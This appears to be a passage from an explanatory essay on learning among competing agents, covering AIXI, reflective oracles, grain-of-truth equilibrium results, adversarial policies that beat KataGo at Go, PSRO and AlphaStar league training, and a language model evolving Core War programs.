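At round 20, A's defection looks like a success because A has averaged 5 since the change, compared with 4 over its lifetime. By round 30, A's average since the change has fallen to 60/20 = 3, no higher than its lifetime average of 90/30 = 3, so A goes back to cooperating. B's average since its own defection is 1, below its lifetime average of 40/30 ≈ 1.33, so B also goes back to cooperating.

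This outcome depends on the players' history. If they had started by defecting, a player that began to cooperate alone would have received 0 instead of 1 and would have undone the change at the next checkpoint. Only a simultaneous switch would have led them to cooperation, as with the two levers. Even after round 30 in the example, A can try defecting again, and its reward will rise until B responds. With a longer interval between checkpoints, A's test would include B's response, but with a shorter one, A would be rewarded for defecting before B had reacted.

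Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber also used opposed interests deliberately, to make a system explore. As Schmidhuber describes it, two self-modifying policies jointly propose experiments, which are programs with a yes-or-no outcome, and bet on the results. The winner receives a reward proportional to the bet, and the loser receives an equal penalty. Each policy therefore gains by finding experiments that surprise the other, and after a loss it has to learn something new to avoid losing again.

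The bets are zero-sum, so if they were the only source of reward, the two policies could never both keep changes made at the same time. A policy might also win more bets only because the other had become worse at predicting. But the experiments can also earn rewards from outside the game, and Schmidhuber argues that a better understanding of the world can bring in these rewards faster. The outside rewards provide a check on progress that winning bets against a changing opponent cannot.

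## Universal predictors that have to predict each other

The success-story algorithm avoids assumptions about the environment by not modeling it. A Bayesian learner can pursue the same goal by starting with a model of every environment that a computer program could produce and using experience to update the probability of each. The environment doesn't have to be stationary, because a program can describe a rabbit that learns. This method has strong guarantees for a single agent, but they no longer apply when the environment contains another agent of the same kind.

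### Every computable environment at once

Ray Solomonoff worked out the prediction half of this idea in the 1960s. His predictor, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, gives each hypothesis a starting weight of about 2^−K, where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of hypotheses that predicted well and lowers the others.

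Marcus Hutter added decisions. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's predictor with the standard theory of rational choice, and by the time of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) he was calling the resulting agent AIXI. At each step t, AIXI picks the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\big)\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\dots e_m\mid a_1\dots a_m)$$

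Here e_k is what the agent perceives at step k, including the reward r_k, and γ_k is the weight it puts on that reward. The last sum runs over the environments ν in AIXI's class and gives the weighted probability of a whole sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. The rest of the formula describes planning, in which AIXI averages over possible percepts and assumes it will choose its best action at every later step. Letting the final step m go to infinity gives the agent an unlimited future.

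The guarantee about AIXI's predictions is easiest to see when the environment involves no chance. Suppose the fox faces a rabbit whose behaviour, including how it learns, takes 100 bits to describe. The fox's mixture of hypotheses then gives the whole sequence of actual events a probability of at least 2^−100, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. This probability at least halves each night the fox gives what happens a probability of one half or less, so there can be at most 100 such nights in the fox's life.

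With chance events, the predictions converge instead of becoming certain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. If the mixture gives the true environment positive weight, then with probability one its probabilities for the whole future approach the true ones. The theorem does not require the Markov property or a stationary environment. But it covers only the future that follows from the agent's actual policy, so an agent can predict that future perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it behaved differently.

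### Why the guarantee lapses among equals

The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class. AIXI's class contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by adding up the contributions of more and more computations. Some of those computations never finish, so the program can't compute how far its current total is below the true probability.

AIXI's choices fall outside this class, even though its mixture belongs to it. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to know which has the higher value, and approximating the two values may never show which one that is. A world that contains another AIXI is therefore outside the class, as Meulemans and colleagues point out. Two AIXIs might still predict each other well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

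Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with a larger class has different beliefs, so its best policy may change and again fall outside the class. The agents also can't just simulate each other. If the fox runs the rabbit's program to find out where the rabbit will hide, and the rabbit's program runs the fox's, neither simulation finishes.

What the agents need is a class of policies that already contains the best policies for agents who believe in that class.

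### A grain of truth

Game theorists had encountered this requirement in a simpler setting. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players of an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs, observe each other's actions and always choose a best response to their beliefs. In a discussion paper with the same title, they say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. If this holds for every player, each one eventually predicts the course of play accurately. Because they also best respond to these predictions, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

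*A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, by Sandroni and Werlang, shows that the same condition doesn't produce even approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games, so the infinite horizon matters.

The theorem also leaves open which equilibrium the players reach. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The players don't know t, which may be infinite. A player who expects the other to defect from round 100 does best to defect from round 99, which is a strategy of the same kind. The beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

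This class is fragile. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player that thinks it may be facing tit-for-tat may benefit from cooperating again after a defection, which no strategy in the original class does.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this difficulty arises in many repeated games. If the players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play.

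The burrow game is a simple example of the conflict. Suppose each animal has a list of fixed rules that the other might be following, and gives each one a nonzero probability. If the rabbit's rule is on the fox's list, the fox learns to predict it and finds the rabbit nearly every night. Likewise, the rabbit escapes nearly every night if the fox's rule is on its list. These outcomes can't both happen, so at least one animal's rule is missing from the other's list.

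Random play would remove the contradiction, since neither animal could then predict the other, but an optimising animal has a reason to choose one particular burrow unless both look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact to prove an impossibility result in 2001. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains the argument for the burrow game, usually called matching pennies. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players almost never randomise. As a result, they fail to learn to predict each other and don't approach equilibrium.

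These players fail because each is trying to outguess someone who is doing the same, whereas uncoupled dynamics fail because players don't know each other's payoffs.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a more general version of his result. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, narrows it by arguing that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in a diverse set. He shows that this weaker requirement can be met in a class of games that includes coordination games, where the players gain by acting alike. This fits the burrow example, because players who want to be predictable have no reason to play a strategy outside each other's lists.

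### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues constructed a large class that does contain a grain of truth. They used a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced the year before. An oracle is an imaginary component that a program can query for answers no program could compute by itself. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle.

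Such questions can lead to paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong.

The oracle avoids the contradiction because it has to be right only when the true probability differs from p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. For the contrary program, it says yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold p, so a random answer is allowed. If a program may run forever without an output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either answer. Fallenstein and co-authors proved that an oracle can satisfy all these conditions at once, for every program.

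Leike and colleagues then close the circle as follows:

1. The class contains every environment that a randomised program can produce with access to the oracle, which fills in any missing probability.
2. A Bayesian mixture of all these environments is itself an environment in the class.
3. To choose between two actions whose values V₁ and V₂ lie between 0 and 1, an agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + (V₁ − V₂)/2. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½ and takes the first action if the answer is yes.
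4. The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so an environment containing it is also in the class.

The third step solves the problem that put AIXI outside its own class. When two actions have equal value, an agent could calculate the values ever more precisely without learning which action to choose. The oracle gives an answer anyway, and either answer leads to an optimal action.

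### The fox and the rabbit consult the oracle

Let f be the probability that the fox searches left and r the probability that the rabbit hides on the left. Suppose the fox asks the oracle whether r > ½, and searches left if the answer is yes. The rabbit asks whether f > ½, and hides on the right if the answer is yes.

- If f were above ½, the oracle would have to tell the rabbit yes. The rabbit would always hide on the right, so the oracle would tell the fox no, and f would be 0.
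- If f were below ½, the rabbit would always hide on the left, so the oracle would tell the fox yes, and f would be 1.
- So f must be exactly ½. By the same reasoning r must be ½, since any other value would make the fox's search certain.

The only consistent oracle answers both questions at random with equal odds. Each animal follows the answer it gets, so together they play the game's Nash equilibrium, though neither has a rule for randomizing.

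The odds can also be unequal. If a rabbit caught on the left is worth 2 to the fox and one caught on the right is worth 1, the fox should search left whenever r is above ⅓, so it asks about ⅓ instead of ½. The rabbit's payoffs and question stay the same. Then f must still be ½, but r must be ⅓. The oracle tells the fox yes half the time and the rabbit yes two thirds of the time, even though the probability the rabbit asks about is exactly ½. At the threshold, then, the answers supply the random choices that make everyone's behaviour consistent, and carry no information about the opponent.

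A third game shows why all the players have to use the same oracle. Two friends want to meet, and each goes to the left burrow if the oracle answers that the other probably will. It is consistent for both to go left, for both to go right, or for both to choose at random with equal odds, so this game has several reflective oracles. If one friend uses an oracle under which both go left, and the other uses one under which both go right, they miss each other, and each oracle is wrong about the friend who used the other one.

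### Which agents approach equilibrium

Leike and colleagues, and nine years later Wyeth and colleagues, studied agents that start with different amounts of knowledge but all share one reflective oracle.

| Agents | What they know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agents | The game and each other's policies | Optimal policies exist that form a Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian agents | A repeated game, but not the others' policies | Play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium |
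| Bayesian agents | Neither the game nor the others' policies | No general guarantee |
| Thompson samplers | Neither the game nor the others' policies | The probability that each agent is playing an approximate best response approaches 1 |

The 2016 paper treated the second result as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the paper's three authors, say that it neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies it needed, and they supply both. They also drop the earlier claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. It is enough that each player's beliefs cover all strategies a program can carry out with the shared oracle, and that the players know their payoffs and see each other's moves.

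Knowing the game is essential. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play the burrow game without knowing its rules. The fox searches left, left, right, over and over, while the rabbit always hides on the left. The fox catches the rabbit on two nights out of three. The fox could catch the rabbit every night, and the rabbit could escape every night, but both start with a strong belief that any departure from their routine would lead to zero reward forever, and neither ever tests this belief. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth and correctly predict what happens while they keep to their routines, so a grain of truth is not sufficient for good play.

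An agent using Thompson sampling explores by drawing one environment at random from its current beliefs, acting as if it were the true one for a certain number of steps, and then drawing again. The fox would eventually draw an environment in which leaving its routine is safe, and would then test whether it is. Earlier work had shown that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in any environment of the class. When several such agents interact, each one's environment includes the others, and the class contains that environment too, so the agents converge to approximate best responses. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the original multi-agent proofs.

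The result holds for any computable game, even one with hidden information that is never repeated. But "best" means best from the agent's current position, so an agent that explores its way into a state where every action earns nothing is playing a best response from then on. The guarantee doesn't cover the reward lost through exploring, and the theorem gives no rate at which the agents approach equilibrium.

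Neither impossibility result rules this out. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Nachbar's theorem assumes roughly that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the random strategy might well take. The oracle allows random strategies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, but the class allows only payoffs that programs can produce. The oracle is also free to complete unfinished computations in ways that shift the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

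That last point seems to me the least comfortable part of the solution. In the burrow game, the agents reach equilibrium because a shared device adjusts their beliefs until they are perfectly indifferent. Real agents have nothing that does this.

### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far treat their own policy as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents instead hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent's own behaviour together. The agent therefore learns from its own actions as well as from what it perceives. If it cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates, and similar agents may also cooperate in those universes.

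This changes what counts as a best response. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice as itself with probability q, whichever choice that is. Then it expects

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q+5(1-q)$$

Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own always concludes that defecting is better, even against an exact copy of itself. Philosophers call this causal decision theory, and they call treating one's own choice as evidence about the opponent's evidential decision theory. They disagree about which is rational. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential theory, partly because it permits this kind of cooperation.

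They also argue that the belief in similarity follows from the preference for short programs. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents that size takes about 2,000 bits. A universe with two copies of one agent takes only 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice, so it starts with far more weight.

So, unlike Nash equilibrium, their equilibrium concepts don't hold the other agents' policies fixed when one agent considers a change. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how the others' policies are actually related to its own. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be best given the agent's own beliefs about that relation, and experience must not contradict those beliefs.

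Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including themselves. The agents need to meet additional conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium. For more general environments, where agents have private observations, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence only to a subjective equilibrium in which those observations may be correlated.

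The weaker concept allows agents to hold false beliefs that their observations never contradict. For example, two agents that always cooperate never find out what would happen if one of them defected. Each may be cooperating because it wrongly believes that the other is similar. For agents that treat themselves as separate from the world, Kalai and Lehrer showed that such untested errors are harmless in repeated games, because some true Nash equilibrium produces nearly the same play. The extra conditions suggest that no equally general result holds for embedded agents.

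Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Without some such device, the grain of truth is missing again. For example, they cite work by Wyeth and Hutter from the same year on an agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict its actions and percepts jointly, but whose own behaviour lies outside the class of things it can predict.

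### What remains uncomputable

No program can compute AIXI's choices or a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. If one could compute the oracle's probabilities, a second program could use it to find the probability of a yes answer about its own behaviour, then do the opposite of the more likely answer. Unlike a query to the oracle, which returns a random answer, this calculation would give the same result every time, so the second program's behaviour would be certain. The oracle would then have to predict that behaviour with certainty, but its prediction would be wrong.

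Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. The program considers the first k questions, allows only answers that are multiples of 2^−k, runs each program in those questions for k steps, and checks whether the answers are consistent so far. If they are, it goes on to k + 1, and if it gets stuck, it backtracks. Each part of the answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has. The first ten questions alone have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, although the search need not visit them all.

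*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI itself as limit-computable, but Meulemans and colleagues, citing later results, say that with an infinite horizon this is true only of a version that may fall slightly short of the best value.

The convergence theorems apply to agents that use the finished oracle. An agent with a deadline must stop the search at some point, and the theorems don't guarantee how well it will then do. Two agents that run the search separately might also converge to different oracles unless they test the candidates in the same order. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for real players, though they suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

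## Go programs trained by self-play and the opponents that beat them

A reflective oracle supplies exact best responses, but real programs have to learn approximate ones. Programs for the board game Go do this mostly by playing against themselves. One of them, KataGo, became far stronger than any human this way, but it lost almost every game to an opponent that a novice could beat.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

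### How KataGo learns and what its rating measures

KataGo's neural network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo searches ahead, using the network to choose promising sequences of moves and to judge the positions they lead to. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

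In self-play, KataGo plays both sides of each game, then trains its neural network to predict the moves its search favored and which side won. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, this training improves the network, which in turn improves later searches. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had beaten top professionals, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

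If a network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe during self-play, its opponent makes the same mistake and doesn't attack the group, so the network may never lose a game because of the error.

Developers track progress with Elo ratings, which give each player one number. A player rated d points above another should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

KataGo's ratings come from games among its own networks, so a rising rating mainly shows that new networks beat older ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo with 512 visits was over 600 points above the best human, who should therefore win at most about 3 per cent of games. They had to link KataGo to human players through a chain of matches between other programs, so the estimate assumes that strength is transitive.

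### An adversary trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, the victim. The victim was a frozen copy that no longer learned, so the adversary faced a stationary environment. Its training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

- The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
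- When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. It could query this network but could not see its internal weights.
- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. Later the victim also searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary got the victim to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a victim that did not search. The researchers then prevented the victim from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost every game after that change.

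Repeating the training against the protected victim produced a second adversary with a completely different method. This adversary also beat KataGo when it didn't have the protection, as the table shows. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
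| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is superhuman with a few hundred search visits per move, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The estimate of the adversary's win rate at ten million visits is imprecise because it comes from 50 games, but the true rate is very probably above 57 per cent.

The adversary wins by capturing a ring of stones:

1. It places a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop.
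2. It surrounds the loop from outside.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the loop and captures all of it.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. More search helps in some positions. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had blundered with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

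Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that humans almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on a public server.

### Three players in a circle

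The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on the public server, where its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The novice therefore beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. The adversary was at some disadvantage against humans, since it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because their adversaries transferred poorly even between different versions of KataGo.

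Wang and colleagues present the circle as evidence against an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because two of the three players are weak and results among strong players could still be transitive. The circle does refute the assumption that a program which beats all strong players will also beat weak ones.

### Average strength and exploitability

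Let u(π, σ) be the probability that policy π beats policy σ when chance decides who plays black. Average strength is the weighted average over all possible opponents that served earlier to define global progress. Exploitability is

$$E(\pi)=\max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi)-\tfrac12$$

Unlike average strength, exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against π. The ½ is the value of this game, the share of wins a perfect player can secure against any opponent. In games with other payoffs, exploitability is the amount by which a best response's payoff exceeds the game's value.

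KataGo with 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47, out of a possible 0.50. It can still be very strong on average, because almost none of the opponents it normally plays try to build rings around its stones.

An adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, too many for anyone to compute the exact value, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker missed a weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

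KataGo's problem also differs from that of the fox, which loses because it always searches the left burrow and is therefore predictable. KataGo loses because it misjudges certain positions, and playing more randomly would not correct those misjudgements. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player could always make the same move in the same position without becoming exploitable.

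### Defences and new adversaries

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a defended network, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The researchers judged each defence by training new adversaries against it. Because exploitability is infeasible to compute exactly, they also compared the computation needed to train the adversary with that used to train the victim.

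| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
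| | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The paper's introduction gives higher win rates for two of the ring attacks, 92 and 90 per cent, but not the amount of search the victim used.

The gift adversary found a new weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The other successful attacks were variations on the ring, with different shapes inside or around it. These differences hardly matter to a human, since even an amateur can save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

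The second defence was a deliberate arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved victim. With enough search, the final victim beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. The researchers attribute this historical progress to training data that still included games from every round and so served as an archive. The progress did not extend to new opponents. The separately trained adversary could still beat the final victim, although it almost always lost once the victim searched more.

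The defence also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo network beat the final victim in 66 per cent of games. This gives another circle, in which the final victim beats the original adversary, which beats the original KataGo, which beats the final victim. Two of the three are very strong, so this circle is better evidence than the one with the novice that strong Go players need not form a single ranking.

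The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, by self-play from scratch. It reached roughly the level of top humans but also lost to the ring attack. Its adversary's training used more compute than the victim's only when the training inherited from the original adversary was included. The extra training took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the victim.

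The result makes it unlikely that convolution alone is the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining one. But the transformer had received less than 3 per cent of the original KataGo's training, so a larger one might still do better.

In April 2026 the KataGo training site announced a large new network and began using it for self-play. Stronger play against other networks doesn't show that the ring weakness has gone. The 2024 tests suggest that only adversaries trained against the new networks could show that it has.

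### Training against a population

If self-play fails to correct errors because both players share them, training against more varied opponents could help, as Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest. The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player plays a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour.

Suppose the fox and the rabbit both start on the left and choose left whenever the two burrows look equally good. After ten nights, the fox has searched left three times and the rabbit has hidden there five times. Each animal then stays on one side for longer and longer stretches, but the share of nights it has spent on each side approaches one half. In two-player zero-sum games with exact best responses, average play always approaches equilibrium. As with low-regret learners, the guarantee covers the average policy,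 not the latest one. A Go program that relied on this guarantee would have to draw one of its past networks at random before each game.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more flexible method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" here is just a procedure that finds a best response. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
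2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and choose a mixture of policies for each player, for example the small game's Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the opponent's mixture, add it to the set and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players might start with rock. The best response to rock is paper, and if rock and paper are the only moves, the equilibrium is for both to play paper. The best response to paper is scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each with probability ⅓, and no response to that does better than break even.

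If the players had instead used pure self-play, which puts all the weight on the newest policy, they would have gone from scissors back to rock and kept cycling. Putting equal weight on all past policies gives a form of fictitious play.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO with exact best responses and equilibrium mixtures eventually reaches an equilibrium, because it adds a new policy whenever some policy can gain against the current mixture, and the number of policies is finite. But the mixtures need not improve steadily. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat the current mixture every time until PSRO adds the third move. In the worst case, PSRO has to add every policy in the game, which is infeasible in Go.

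The best-known large system of this kind is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and command armies in real time. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes its "league" of three kinds of agent:

- Main agents train against themselves and all past players in the league.
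- Main exploiters train only against the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all past players.

All three regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league. The exploiters can then return to a policy that DeepMind trained on human games, which makes them more likely to find a new line of attack. In *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, DeepMind explains that exploiters are meant to expose the main agent's flaws, even if they do badly against everyone else. They have much the same role as Wang and colleagues' adversary, except that the main agent keeps learning.

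According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players, which is a measure of its average strength. The league that trained it has no convergence theorem like those for fictitious play and PSRO, because its matchmaking and resets are practical choices. But if the league's main exploiters could find exact best responses, their win rates would at least measure how exploitable each main agent was.

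### When the best response is only learned

In Go and StarCraft II, a neural network has to learn the response, and it may miss the best one. Let σ be the current policy or mixture and β the response that training finds. Then

$$E(\sigma)=\big[u(\beta,\sigma)-\tfrac12\big]+\big[\max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma)-u(\beta,\sigma)\big]$$

A Go program's exploitability is the gain made against it by the opponent found in training, plus the amount by which that opponent falls short of a true best response. Developers can measure the gain by playing games, but nobody knows the shortfall. When the gain reaches zero, training appears to have converged, but exploitability may still be as large as the shortfall.

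KataGo shows how large this underestimate can be. If the next network in its self-play run beat the current one in 52 per cent of games, a developer who treated that network as the best response would estimate an exploitability of 0.02. The adversary's results show that the exploitability is at least 0.47, so the estimate would be too low by at least 0.45.

The same error undermines the other guarantees. In fictitious play, averaging over past networks protects against an attack only if some of those networks can withstand it. If the learner never discovers the ring attack, all of them may be vulnerable to it. PSRO can also stop too early, because the learner may fail to find an improvement that exists.

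PSRO also takes a lot of computation because its table of results grows quickly. With k policies for each of n players, the table has kⁿ entries, and each entry needs enough games to average out luck. Recent work, including *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), aims to reduce this computation. That would allow a larger population, but it would not help much if all the members target the same kind of weakness.

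There is evidence of this problem in both games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters each given a specific goal were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which suggests that the original league had missed some. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, each adversary started from the previous one, and all nine attacked rings. The gift attack came from a separate run, which started from an early adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings.

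## Language models that evolve programs against rivals and evaluators

KataGo improved by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network. Two systems published in 2026 instead evolve programs written by a language model, whose own numbers stay fixed. The model proposes a change to a program, and if the new version passes a test, it is kept as a starting point for further changes. Digital Red Queen tests new programs by having them fight earlier ones, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine relies partly on evaluation by another program, which also evolves.

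### Programs that fight for a virtual machine

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors in Redcode, a language that resembles the machine code of a simple processor. A simulator places the warriors at random in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A process dies when it executes a DAT instruction, so a warrior can kill a rival by writing DATs where the rival is about to execute. Nothing separates code from data, and warriors can copy themselves, scan the memory for enemies or rewrite their own code. If a warrior starts extra processes, its rivals have to stop all of them to kill it.

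Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, write and modify warriors. Each run went as follows:

1. Start with one warrior written by a human, w₀.
2. In round t, search for a new warrior that does as well as possible in a battle with the earlier champions, w₀ to w_{t−1}.
3. Add the best warrior found to the list as w_t, leave the older champions unchanged, and begin the next round.

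A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps. With N warriors, the simulator hands out N units of fitness evenly over the battle, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's share:

$$F_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j}$$

Here A is 1 if warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 otherwise. In a duel where one warrior dies a quarter of the way through, the survivor scores 1.75 and the other 0.25. The game is constant-sum as long as someone survives.

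Training differs from a series of duels because all the old champions fight in the same battle. In a battle of three warriors, one that hides while the other two destroy each other early can score nearly 3 without attacking.

The search within a round keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. Each cell holds the best warrior of its kind. At each step, the search picks a warrior at random, asks the language model to improve it, and keeps the result if its cell is empty or it beats the warrior already there. The model receives a Redcode manual and the warrior's code but no battle results, so all the learning happens through selection. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

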